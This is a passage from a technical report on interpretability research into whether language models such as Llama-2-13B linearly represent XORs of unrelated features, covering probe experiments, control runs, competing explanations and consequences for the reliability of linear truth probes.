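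Marks did not see how a linear probe could learn this, because centring had removed the information about which answer word was present. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that centring removes the direction for "true" but leaves the direction for the XOR, which the team had seen in plots of the activations. If a, b and their XOR each have a direction, a weighted sum of the three can compute any logical function of a and b, so Shah thought it plausible that models produce XORs by default.

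CCS needs an XOR to work. When a film review is followed by a claim that its sentiment is positive or negative, whether the claim is correct depends on the XOR of the review's sentiment and the word used. Further centring that removed the "banana" XOR would probably remove this useful one too.

Shah did not expect models to do this for arbitrary features. Marks thought even the weaker version was "absolutely bonkers", partly because it seemed to imply that probes would fail on any new kind of text, and they often don't.

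### The claim

Marks named the claim "representation of arbitrary XORs", or RAX. In its strongest form, the claim is that any language model that linearly represents features a and b also linearly represents a XOR b, even if a XOR b isn't useful to the model.

Here, "linearly represents" means only that some linear probe classifies the feature accurately, which is close to what this report calls separable. Marks adopted this weak meaning for convenience and would normally require, at a minimum, that the model use the direction. RAX therefore does not imply that the XOR is readable to within a small error, that it has a direction of its own, or that later layers use it.

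Even this weak claim fails in its strongest form, which also covers XORs of XORs, because Llama-2-13B doesn't have room to represent all the XORs of 25 or more freely varying features. The version worth testing covers only XORs of pairs of basic features.

The definition also causes a smaller problem. Marks assumed that a model that linearly represents a and b automatically does the same for their AND and OR. A commenter gave a counterexample in which two coordinates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each feature is on when its coordinate is above 1/2. A line separates each feature perfectly, but no line separates their AND, and the best diagonal line gets one point in twelve wrong. Marks accepted the counterexample. AND and OR are automatically linearly represented only when the activations for each of the four combinations of a and b cluster around their average. The 75 percent baseline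 for XOR also assumes something like this clustering.

### Alice, Bob and the cities

Marks's main experiment used about 1,500 true and false statements about which country a city is in, and a negated version of each. Half of the plain statements got the prefix "Alice:" and the other half "Bob:", and each negated statement got the same prefix as its plain version. The three features are whether the prefix is "Alice", whether the statement contains "not", and whether the statement is true.

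| Prefix | Statement | Alice | Not | True | Alice XOR not | Not XOR true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice | The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice | The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

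Each activation vector came from layer 14 of the model's 40, at the last token of the text. That token is always a full stop, so any information about "Alice" or "not" in the vector must have come from earlier tokens. Marks fitted the probes by logistic regression on 80 percent of the statements and tested them on the remaining 600 or so.

With about 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any labelling of the training data, including a random one. The held-out test matters because high training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model linearly represents a feature.

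The probes classified the XORs perfectly or almost perfectly on the held-out statements. The design balances "Alice" and "not" exactly, so a probe that uses only those two features should score about 75 percent on their XOR, give or take two or three points by chance on a test set of this size. As the first section showed, a linear probe can separate an XOR perfectly only if the presence of one feature changes what the other contributes to the average activation vector. The near-perfect accuracy is therefore strong evidence that this happens in Llama-2-13B.

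Marks also repeated the test after centring the negated and the plain statements separately, as CCS does with its two halves. After this step, a linear probe cannot do well on "not" and can no longer use the OR shortcut for the XOR of "Alice" and "not". If "Alice" shifted the average activation vector by the same amount in both groups, then after centring the "Alice" statements would have the same average in both groups, and so would the "Bob" statements. An XOR probe would be right in one group wherever it was wrong in the other, and would score about 50 percent instead of 75. But the probes still did well on this XOR, and on the XOR of "not" and truth.

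The XOR is much less prominent than the features it combines. Principal component analysis ranks the directions in a set of activation vectors by how much the vectors vary along them. "Not" appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards. That is still a high rank among 5,120 dimensions, although the texts were so uniform that little else could vary. One commenter wondered whether the effect depends on such short and similar texts.

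Marks reported the probes' accuracy but not how far apart the on and off cases were. The experiment therefore shows that the XOR is separable, or very nearly so, but does not show that it is readable.

Probes also read the XORs perfectly or almost perfectly in two other formats. In one, the name came at the end of the statement, and Marks took the activation vector at the name. In the other, the input was random text generated by a Llama model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

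### How unrelated were the features?

RAX is surprising only if the model has no use for the XOR, which is clearer for some feature pairs than for others.

The last column of the table is the least surprising. "Not XOR true" indicates whether the city is in the named country, whatever the sentence claims. To judge "Chicago is not in the United States", a model would sensibly work out where Chicago is first and then apply the "not". Here the XOR looks like the basic feature, from which the model derives the truth of the whole sentence.

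Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (*Truth is Universal*, NeurIPS 2024) found this XOR in several models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They describe two directions that together separate true statements from false ones. Along one direction, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, the sides swap for negated statements, so this direction tracks the XOR of truth and negation. This is independent evidence for one of the XORs that Marks found, but that XOR is the one a model has the best reason to compute.

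Shah made a similar point about "Alice XOR not". A model might routinely combine "not" with whatever else is in the sentence, because that is how negation works. It could then compute many XORs with "not" and use only some of them. Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis and offered the XOR of "contains true" and "contains banana" as a clearer example of a useless XOR. It's hard to think of any text that it would make easier to predict. Much of the case for truly arbitrary XORs therefore depends on this pair.

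### Accuracies below 50 percent

Several readers noticed that some probes scored below 50 percent on held-out statements in a control experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. A probe that has learned nothing should score about 50 percent, so a lower score suggests a problem with the data.

Marks traced it to the way the data were split. The data were balanced as a whole, so any imbalance in the training set meant the opposite imbalance in the test set. Suppose there are ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. In 56 percent of splits, both sets are balanced. In the other 44 percent, both test statements have the same truth value. If both are false, the training set has five true and three false statements about India, so the probe learns that India suggests "true" and gets both test statements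 wrong. A probe that relied only on this cue would average 28 percent accuracy.

Pairing statements with their negations can have the same effect. If Marks split the plain and negated statements independently, four out of five test statements had their counterpart in the training set. A probe that memorised "Kaifeng with Mexico" as false would then get the negated version wrong, because a statement and its negation always have opposite truth values.

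This flaw makes the result stronger for the most important XOR, "Alice XOR not". A statement and its negation have the same prefix but differ in "not", so they have opposite values of this XOR, and a probe that memorised the city would again give the wrong answer. The probes still scored nearly 100 percent. Memorising would help with "not XOR true", however, because that feature has the same value for a statement and its negation.

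Marks then ran the probes again on 10,000 inputs. Each was a random text followed by either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely, then "true" or "false", and then "banana" or "shed". The scores far below 50 percent disappeared. Marks treated this as a check on the method and thought a deeper test would need features that depend on more than the presence of a single word.

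Small choices of this kind affect probing results in general. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists others, including the optimiser, regularisation strength, and how the researcher handles classes of unequal size. It also notes that probes can score well on control tasks with random labels because activation vectors have so many dimensions.

### Attempts to repeat the result

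Two commenters on the post reported weaker results. The first used a model internal to their organisation, put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon product reviews, and probed for the name, the review's sentiment and the XOR of the two. The probes were at least 90 percent accurate on the name and the sentiment, but at most 75 percent accurate on the XOR, depending on the layer.

This is about what a probe would score with no XOR signal. If the sentiment probe is right 90 percent of the time, the OR shortcut gets 90 percent of the "Bob" reviews right and half of the "Alice" reviews, which averages 70 percent. With a perfect sentiment probe, the shortcut would get 75 percent. A clear XOR signal would have given an accuracy close to the sentiment probe's. The commenter had low confidence in the result and expected to update it. Unlike "not" or "banana", sentiment isn't determined by a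 single word, so the result may mean that XORs are easier to find when both features are simple.

The second report concerned Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which released copies saved throughout training. The XOR probe beat the 75 percent baseline only in the last layer and at training step 16,000 of 143,000. This is weak evidence, because checking many layers and saved copies will sometimes produce a score slightly above the baseline by luck. If the effect is real, it may need a larger model.

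The comments do not give enough detail to explain why these results differ from those on Llama-2-13B. The models, features and texts all differed, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

### Tests since 2024

The closest thing to a systematic test is a study of a different question, Zeng and Wang's *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026). It covered 11 open Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each trial, the model saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and had to answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $25 or $5. The correct answer for every word reversed whenever a hidden context changed, and the model had to detect the change from its mistakes.

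They sorted the activation vectors from correct trials into eight groups by context, response and outcome. Eight groups can be divided into two sets of four in 35 ways, and they trained a linear probe on each division. Three of the 35 divisions are the basic variables, three are their pairwise XORs, and one is the XOR of all three. To measure how many logical functions can be read from a population of neurons, neuroscientists use the share of such divisions that a probe can learn. If the probes succeed on all 35 divisions, every XOR of the three variables is linearly separable in the model's activations.

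Zeng and Wang, however, focus on four divisions: context, response, outcome and a grouping of the four words into pairs. Every correct answer reverses with the context, so context XOR correct response has one value for the words that take "left" in the first context and the other value for the rest. Probes distinguished any two of the words with about 99 percent accuracy, so this XOR is easy to read, but only because the word itself determines it. To do the task, the model has to compute the correct response, which is the XOR of the context and the word's group.

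Their parallelism score is more closely related to the mechanism behind readable XORs. It is 1 if a change of context shifts the average activation vector in the same direction for every word, which would make an XOR of context and word hard to read linearly. The score was about 0.50 in sessions where the model generalised from its first mistake and 0.41 in sessions where it did not. So the effect of the context depended on the word, though some of the shortfall from 1 must be noise, because each average came from few trials.

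The researchers also sampled some trials more than once when a group had fewer than 15 correct trials, so copies of the same trial could appear in both the training and test data. This would raise the decoding accuracies somewhat. More importantly, the variables are all connected by a single task, so the results provide little evidence about XORs of unrelated features.

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) taught Llama 3 models logical rules, such as "blue or green triangle", through examples in the prompt. Its second experiment was meant to find the simpler operations from which a model builds such rules, which might have shown how it represents XOR, but the April 2025 write-up lists the results as pending.

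In July 2025, *Compressed Computation* still cited Marks's post for the claim that XOR directions are common in language models. No systematic test of RAX on many unrelated feature pairs seems to have followed. The direct evidence is a handful of pairs in Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, plus two informal attempts that found little or nothing. The Llama-2-13B results are good evidence that XORs with no obvious use can be separable in a real model. It is unknown how often this happens and whether it holds for the much larger models of 2026.

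## Why would a model make XORs it has no use for readable?

Probes could find even the apparently useless "true XOR banana" in Llama-2-13B. Marks and commenters on the post suggested five explanations. One is that the XORs arise by accident, as they would even in an untrained model. In the other four, training helps produce them.

### Chance

An activation vector at layer 14 results from many successive weighted sums and nonlinear functions. It contains thousands of different mixtures of a and b, and some direction may separate their XOR by chance. The random-layer theorem of Hänni and colleagues makes this idea precise. If chance is the explanation, the XOR signal should be faint, because nothing in training strengthens it, and it should also appear in a model with random weights.

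Marks tested whether chance could explain the result by shuffling the numbers within the rows of each of Llama-2-13B's weight matrices. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but keeps simple statistics, such as the typical size of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", because even a shuffled model gives a word the same vector every time it appears, but they could no longer read whether the statement was true. The probe for "Alice XOR not" did not beat the 75 percent accuracy that a probe can get by predicting OR instead of XOR, so Marks concluded that chance was not the explanation.

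Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, ran a different control with artificial data. Each input was a list of features, each either 1 or −1. The inputs passed through ten random ReLU layers, each of which added its output to its input. Probes could not read the XORs of these features, but they could when each input consisted of many copies of a shorter list, which made the features highly redundant. Roger thought features in language models are often redundant, but perhaps not to this extent.

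Roger's result is what the theory predicts. Every feature varies in every input, so the features are not sparse. Redundancy helps because it means fewer features for the same width. If 1,000 numbers hold 1,000 independent features, there are 499,500 pairwise XORs, and by the earlier rank argument, weighted sums of those numbers can capture at most 0.2 percent of an XOR's variation on average. If the same 1,000 numbers hold 50 copies of each of 20 features, there are only 190 XORs, and the layer has room for all of them.

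### Why did shuffling remove the XOR?

The shuffled Llama model is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Its vectors have 5,120 dimensions, and a random layer of that width with three features on gives an AND with a typical error of about 0.08. The XOR's error is twice that, about 0.17, so a threshold at 1/2 would be right more than 99 percent of the time. The model is therefore wide enough for readable XORs if the theorem's other conditions hold.

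The error in reading the XOR grows in proportion to the number of active features. With twenty active, it would be about 1.1, and the reading would do worse than the OR shortcut. But only features that vary from text to text add scatter, since a probe can absorb anything constant, and Marks's statements all follow one template and differ mainly in the city, the country, the name and the "not". The number of features therefore fully explains Roger's result but probably doesn't fully explain Marks's.

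The small number of examples matters more. Marks fitted 5,120 weights to about 2,400 statements. Suppose the on and off cases of an XOR lie two standard deviations apart in one direction, and the activations scatter equally in all 5,120 directions. A probe along that direction would score 84 percent, but one fitted to 2,400 examples would score about 71 percent. The same number of examples was enough for the trained model, so its XOR signal must be much stronger than this. The probe could easily have missed a weak signal in the shuffled model.

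The flawed data split made this more likely because it worked against any "Alice XOR not" probe that memorised cities. The trained model's signal was strong enough to overcome that handicap, but a faint signal might not be.

Attention is the other likely cause. The theorem describes a layer that receives a and b directly, but in the experiment attention heads, which copy information between tokens, had to bring "Alice" and "not" to the final full stop. Trained heads can single out a particular token, but if shuffled heads spread their attention roughly evenly over a dozen tokens, each word arrives at about a twelfth of its strength.

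This hurts XOR much more than it hurts the two features. The proof by Hänni and colleagues developed from the case of neurons that square their input. If a neuron has weights x and y on the two features and receives z from everything else, its output is (xa + yb + z)², which contains the term 2xy·ab. Since ab is the AND, it can be read by averaging the neurons' outputs, with each output weighted in proportion to its neuron's xy. If a and b both arrive at a twelfth of their strength, their own terms shrink by a factor of 12, but the AND term shrinks by a factor of 144. "Alice" and "not" could therefore stay readable while their XOR became unreadable. Marks similarly attributed one poor result in the later run on 10,000 inputs to the word "true" or "false" coming one token before the position that the probe read.

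The shuffled model's results therefore rule out a strong version of the chance explanation, in which any wide network makes XORs easy to read from a couple of thousand examples. Random layers may still contain XORs, however. Settling that would require running the shuffled model on many more texts, with both words placed next to the token that the probe reads.

### Interference between features

Hoagy Cunningham, an interpretability researcher, suggested that the model computes the feature a slightly differently when b is present, rather than computing XOR as such. A consistent difference of this kind is enough for a probe to read the XOR. For example, an attention head gives each token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. If the same head collects both "Alice" and "not", it passes on less of "Alice" when "not" is in the sentence.

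At least one other head has to carry the name unchanged, though. If a single head carried the name, "not" would only shorten the distance between the "Alice" and "Bob" averages. The four averages would form a trapezoid instead of a parallelogram, but its diagonals would still cross, so no line could separate the XOR. Suppose head C splits its attention evenly between the name and any "not", while head D attends only to the name. Each head writes +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, multiplied by the name's share of its attention, in its own direction.

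| Text | Head C | Head D | D − C | D − C, plus 1/2 if "not" is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, no "not" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, no "not" | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice, "not" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bob, "not" | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The last column is "Alice AND not", which gives the XOR when combined with the two features. Neither head has anything to do with logic. Cunningham expected a similar effect in neurons that respond to both features, because a neuron that is already near its maximum because of b can respond less to a.

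In *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, Newgas offers a neuron-based version of this explanation. In the dense circuit from the fourth section, the same neuron classes that give the AND also give the XOR, as 6.67 × (B1 + B2 − 2C). So if a model needs any logical function of a and b, their XOR becomes readable too. The two features need not be related. If a model computes two sets of ANDs on different features, it may use all its neurons for both sets to average out errors. Someone could then read the XOR of one feature from each set. Newgas did not test this last step and had found no solid example of such a circuit in a real language model.

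Cunningham's account predicts a small XOR signal, because the two versions of feature a should be nearly alike. Marks first saw the XOR in the sixth or later principal component, which fits that prediction. Cunningham acknowledged that this is weak evidence, since XORs would probably be faint even if the model computed them because they were useful. Cunningham also proposed training a small network on a task that does not need XORs, or building one by hand, and then probing it for them. The random and trained Universal AND layers come close to this test, and XOR is readable from both.

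The shuffled model should have some interference too, since its heads also divide a fixed amount of attention. Interference can explain the difference between the two models only if it is much stronger in trained heads, which concentrate on particular tokens. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Many weak clues

Marks gave the most weight to an explanation that also starts from useful computation. A model has good reason to compute the AND of "Michael" and "Jordan", because together they name a famous person, and this makes their XOR readable too. "Alice" and "not" have no such joint meaning, but many useful features may be slightly more common when both are present than either word alone would suggest. A probe could add up these small signals to read the XOR.

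Marks also found this account somewhat surprising, because near-perfect accuracy requires either very many such features or a few with little noise. A rough calculation supports this doubt. Suppose each feature shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation when a and b occur together, and the noise is independent between features. Reading the XOR with 99 percent accuracy then takes about 8,700 features, which is more than the vector has dimensions. If the shift is half a standard deviation, about 350 are enough.

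The texts in the main experiment were so uniform that the scatter may have been small, which would make the account more plausible. The account would then predict lower accuracy on varied texts. The weak result on Amazon reviews fits that prediction, but it also fits any explanation in which the signal is faint. A more specific test would be to decompose the XOR probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder. The components should be interpretable features if useful features carry the signal, and mostly variants of a and b if the signal comes from interference.

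### A stock of combinations for later layers

Perhaps the XORs do help, at least on some texts. Shah pointed out that later layers often need logical functions of binary features, so training may reward a model for making them available. But "true XOR banana" has no evident use on any text, so Marks thought this explanation could only work if the model had learned a general tendency to compute many XORs, including some it never needs.

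The pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that computing unused XORs might help because the early layers of a language model run before the model has identified the task. It could therefore be useful for them to compute many combinations in advance and for later layers to pick out the relevant ones. Gwern compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network produces many features and only the final weighted sum is trained. As the third section showed, making every pairwise AND readable takes no specific information in the weights, so a large number of combinations would use little of the model's capacity.

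If Gwern's suggestion is right, XORs without a clear use should disappear from a model that predicts its training text almost perfectly. They should also disappear under methods that remove unnecessary computation, such as training for sparsity or training a small model to imitate a large one. Deleting them should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. No one seems to have tested any of these predictions.

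Marks sketched a hypothetical explanation in which the layers up to the fifth compute every XOR and later layers compute only what they need. This could explain XORs of single words, such as "Alice XOR not", but not necessarily XORs with the truth of a statement, which the model can work out only later. Another commenter argued that XOR probes should instead do worse in layers before 14, because training favours general representations from which a single weighted sum can answer many questions, and these take several layers to build. The commenter also thought the shuffled model was a poor test, since random weights would not produce such representations. In the small Pythia model, the XOR probe beat the baseline only in the last layer, which fits the commenter's prediction better than Marks's, but the evidence is very thin.

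### Marking the basic features

The last explanation is for why the XORs are faint. Basic features are those that are useful for the model to track, and derived features, such as XORs, are logical combinations of them. A feature's salience is how much the activations vary along its direction. Marks considered the possibility that a model records which features are basic and has learned to write derived ones with lower salience. If researchers could find that record, they could use it to list the basic features. Marks thought the idea too tidy to expect of a real model.

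Shah thought the difference would arise even if the model kept no record of which features are basic. Training penalises large weights, so a model should use them only for the features that matter for its predictions. Derived features may also share their directions with more other features, which would cause more interference. Marks replied that giving basic features larger weights would itself be a kind of tracking, which researchers might use to distinguish basic from derived features. Shah accepted this, so the disagreement was mostly about terminology.

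They disagreed more about XORs of many features. A model has no room for all of these, so something must limit them. Shah proposed that an accidental XOR is weaker the more basic features it combines, an idea the discussion came to call the decay postulate. A model could then make most pairwise XORs readable but few XORs of three or more features. Shah expected the same pattern if models compute XORs because they are useful, since XORs of many features rarely are.

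Marks objected to the second half of this because the pairwise XORs in the experiments were already useless, so usefulness can't explain why the model stops at pairs. An algorithm that combines all basic features but not their XORs would need some information about which features are basic.

If the XORs are accidental, however, the decay can come from simple arithmetic without any such information. Suppose each layer passes on its input and adds a tenth of the product of every pair of signals in it. With a, b, c and d all at strength 1, the first layer produces ab at a strength of 0.1. The next layer produces abc from ab and c at about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and abcd from ab and cd at about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The layers treat all signals alike, and combinations of more features are fainter because they come from signals that are already faint. The decay would be slower in more strongly nonlinear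 layers.

Some XORs are too salient to be accidental by-products. Shah answered that both accounts are partly right, because useful XORs become basic features and the rest are by-products. "Not XOR true" is probably one of the useful ones.

### Does the model use any of them?

Probes cannot separate the by-products from the useful XORs, because they show only what is readable. Hänni and colleagues warn that even a direction that explains 80 percent of the variance may not be strong evidence that a model uses the concept. Only an intervention can show use. According to *What if This Modified That* (2021), if a model uses what a probe reads, then an edit that changes the probe's answer should change the model's output to match. For example, if the edit makes the probe attach "wearing my pajamas" to "I", the model should now name "I" as the wearer.

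*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) counts directions as sufficient if activating them improves the behaviour, necessary if suppressing them makes it worse, and specific if comparable random changes don't have the same effect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies similar tests to questions about whether one thing causes another. It pairs each question with its reverse, removes the direction that distinguishes them, and checks whether the model still tells them apart internally. It also replaces a single number, the position along that direction, with the paired question's value and checks whether the model's yes-or-no answer flips.

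The weights that read an XOR also respond to a and b, so an edit to the XOR must leave the readings of a and b unchanged. Otherwise, any effect might come from changes in those readings. Overlap with other features causes the same problem. In a numerical example in *Superposition Without Interference* (2026), interventions on one feature distorted the output less when the feature directions overlapped less.

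How the researcher chooses the direction also matters. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) compared several methods and found that the difference between the average activation vectors of the two classes had a much larger effect on the model's output than the direction that logistic regression finds. Marks fitted the XOR probes by logistic regression, so an edit along one of them that did nothing would be only weak evidence that the model ignores the XOR. With balanced data, taking the difference between the averages also cancels the contributions of a and b, leaving only the amount by which the four averages fail to form a parallelogram.

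No one seems to have published an intervention of this kind on the XORs from Marks's experiments. The result would be easiest to interpret for "not XOR true", because flipping that feature should change what the model says about where the city is. Nobody can say how flipping "true XOR banana" should change the output, so a researcher could only check whether the edit has more effect than a random one.

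### Do later layers ignore faint signals?

Without a direct test, the best evidence comes from studies of how models respond to small disturbances in general. If a network computes in superposition, it needs error correction, and a faint accidental XOR might look just like the noise it removes. In *Interim research report* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim tested for error correction in GPT-2 small by pushing activation vectors from an early layer on ten-token texts in random directions and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions barely changed until a vector had turned by about 40 degrees. When the starting vector was artificial but had the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed immediately. Heimersheim called the flat region around real vectors an activation plateau.

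Heimersheim also found that pushing towards another real activation vector took the model off the plateau sooner than pushing in a random direction, as one would expect if the model responds to true features. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better set of random directions for comparison, and Heimersheim now thinks the choice of comparison may explain much of the difference. An intervention on an XOR would also need the better random directions.

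The plateaus themselves also appear in other models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from one text's early activation vector to another's in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For unrelated texts, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. The jump became sharper with training and with model size, and randomly initialised models did not have it. Llama, GPT, Pythia and Phi models gave similar results, but Gemma did not. *Activation plateaus* (2025) found that the flat regions in GPT-2 Large build up gradually over the layers. These regions disappeared when the researchers held the output of the neuron layers constant, but not when they held the output of attention constant.

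It is less clear that error correction causes the plateaus. Heimersheim warned that GPT-2 may behave oddly on unusual inputs. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activation vectors from sparse-autoencoder features and found no plateaus around them. If the plateaus come from correcting errors in features, either these features are not the ones the model corrects, or combining real features is not enough to make a realistic vector.

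Plateaus also don't show that a model ignores every small difference. When Janiak and colleagues used two texts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily from one to the other, with no plateau. An XOR is also a small difference that occurs in real texts, so it might have a small but steady effect too. If later layers remove accidental XORs as noise, XOR probes should lose accuracy there while probes for a and b keep theirs. Marks reported results only for layer 14 in the main experiment, and the Pythia result is weak evidence against this.

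## Do readable XORs make linear probes unreliable?

A probe may use a faint XOR even if later layers don't, because its weights are fit to whatever separates its training examples. Marks argued that XORs give probes a new way to learn the wrong feature.

### A feature that never varies in training

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe for a, whether a statement is true, using only statements about geography. Let b be whether the statement is about geography, so b is true for every training example. Then a XOR b is always the opposite of a in training, and a probe that reads the XOR and reverses it gets everything right. On any other subject, a XOR b equals a, so the same probe gets everything wrong. Testing on held-out statements about geography doesn't reveal this failure.

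Marks points out that a trained probe learns a weighted sum of a and the XOR, rather than just one of them at random. If their directions are perpendicular and equally salient, the probe weights them equally. When b changes, the XOR's contribution reverses and cancels a's, so the probe does no better than chance.

On this argument, a sentiment probe trained on film reviews should fail on product reviews, because some feature always differs between the two. Researchers usually see performance decline gradually instead, as the new data become less like the training data.

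### How much accuracy does the probe lose?

We can calculate the size of the effect in a small model. Suppose the activations lie at +α along a's direction when a is on and at −α when it is off, measured from the midpoint, and likewise at +γ or −γ along the XOR's direction. Every direction also has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. During training, b is always off, so the XOR equals a.

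A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ on the two directions gives a total that averages ±(w₁α + w₂γ), with noise of standard deviation σ√(w₁² + w₂²). The ratio of the average to the noise is largest when w₁ and w₂ are proportional to α and γ, and logistic regression finds these weights with enough data. The training accuracy is then Φ(√(α² + γ²)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

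When b turns on, the XOR reverses. The average total falls from α² + γ² to α² − γ² while the noise stays the same, so the accuracy becomes Φ((α² − γ²)/(σ√(α² + γ²))). With α = 2 and σ = 1, a probe that read only a would score 97.7 percent on both kinds of data. The trained probe scores as follows:

| Salience of the XOR (γ) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after b changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
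| 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 3 | above 99.9% | 8.3% |

A more salient XOR makes the probe look better in training and perform worse afterwards. But the share of the signal that survives is (α² − γ²)/(α² + γ²), and because the saliences are squared, the loss falls quickly as the XOR becomes less salient. An XOR with half the salience of a removes 40 percent of the signal, and one with a tenth removes only 2 percent.

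But many faint XORs can add up. If 25 features are constant in training and all change afterwards, 25 XORs with a tenth of a's salience harm the probe as much as one XOR with half of a's salience. If only a few change, the rest still agree with a and help the probe. The model therefore predicts a gradual decline in the probe's accuracy, which is what researchers see.

Marks's stronger conclusion, that a change in any one feature reduces the probe to chance accuracy, requires XORs of every order. Suppose nine features are constant in training, and the XOR of each with a is as salient as a. Ten directions then agree with a, and changing one of the nine features reverses only one direction, so the probe still works. If the XOR of a with every group of these features were equally salient, each constant feature would be in half of the directions, and changing it would cancel the signal completely.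 As the third section showed, a model cannot represent that many XORs.

### Varying b in training

The problem disappears if b is on in half of the training examples, independently of a. The XOR then matches a in half of the examples, so it is uncorrelated with a. The probe gives it no weight and scores 97.7 percent whether b is on or off.

Even a little variation in b during training helps. With α = 2 and γ = 1, a least-squares probe trained with b on in a tenth of its examples scores about 95 percent when b is always on at test time, up from 91 percent without that variation.

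Varying b also removes every larger XOR that includes b, such as a XOR b XOR c, even if c stays constant. A researcher therefore has to vary each feature but doesn't have to handle each combination separately.

### Noise and the size of the weights

The calculation assumed equal noise in every direction. If the noise differs, the best weight for each direction is its salience divided by the variance of its noise, so an XOR with low salience can get a large weight if its direction has little noise. Suppose a has salience 2 and noise with standard deviation 1, while the XOR has salience 0.5 and noise with standard deviation 0.25. The on and off values are four standard deviations apart for both, so an unregularised probe relies on them equally, and its accuracy falls to 50 percent when b changes.

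A probe that uses the difference between the two classes' average activation vectors weights each direction by salience alone. In the same example, it scores 98.3 percent in training and 96.9 percent after b changes. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, moves a fitted probe closer to this one, because reading a faint signal takes large weights.

Newgas makes this argument in *Compressed Computation* for the dense circuit that the fourth section described. The neurons fall into classes A, B1, B2 and C according to their weights on the two features, and the paper gives these read-outs:

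- first feature: 4A − 4·B1 + (8/3)·B2 − (8/3)·C
- XOR: (20/3)·B1 + (20/3)·B2 − (40/3)·C

The XOR formula is correct, but the other formula recovers the second feature. When only the first feature is on, A and B1 each output 0.15 and the rest output 0, so the total is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. When only the second is on, A and B2 each output 0.15, so the total is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Swapping the coefficients of B1 and B2 recovers the first feature.

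The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the swap leaves the size of the weights unchanged. In a circuit of 1,000 neurons, with each class's weight spread evenly over its members, the XOR weights have a length of 1.82, compared with 0.52 for a single feature. A penalty on squared weights is therefore about 12 times as large for the XOR. Newgas notes that a penalty on absolute weights can favor the XOR instead in some versions of the circuit.

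Newgas concludes that a probe is likely to favour the basic feature. This is correct but incomplete, because a regularised probe still mixes the two directions instead of choosing one. Regularisation stops an XOR with a weak signal and little noise from getting more weight than its salience justifies, but it does not remove the loss in the table.

### Is this just spurious correlation?

Shah, who thought derived features would be less salient than basic ones, suggested two ways a probe could still work. If a were twice as salient as the XOR, the probe might ignore the XOR entirely. Shah doubted this, and in the model above the probe would still give the XOR half as much weight as a. Alternatively, the contribution of a might outweigh the XOR's, so that the answers stay right but with less confidence. The model supports this second possibility, since the errors disappear as the noise shrinks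 whenever α is larger than γ.

Marks accepted that lower salience reduces the problem but thought it did not explain why basic features should be more salient, or why features that never vary should affect probes at all.

Shah also denied that the failure was new. In a paper on goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues described an agent in a simple grid world that learned to collect shields because monsters were nearly always present in training, and kept collecting them when there were no monsters. Marks replied that collecting shields was correlated with a high score in training, so changing the training data to make shields useless would fix the problem, whereas an XOR causes trouble even when no basic features are correlated. Shah answered that a and a XOR b are correlated in training, which makes it the same kind of failure.

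Marks agreed with that description but doubted that better data could solve the problem, since nobody can control for every logical function of every irrelevant feature. For XORs with a, this is too pessimistic, because varying each basic feature in the training data is enough. But the researcher has to know which features to vary. If a researcher doesn't think about language and trains a probe only on English text, the probe has the problem that Marks describes.

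### Truth probes and the word "not"

In Marks's data, a probe trained to recognise true statements on examples with the prefix "Alice:" worked well on examples with "Bob:", but one trained on plain statements did much worse on negated ones. Probes could read XORs from the same activations almost perfectly, so a separable XOR doesn't have to ruin transfer.

The XOR of "not" and truth, which encodes whether the city really is in the named country, is likely to be salient. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same city statements. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement ranks above every true one.

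From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements. Their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but recovered in the middle layers.

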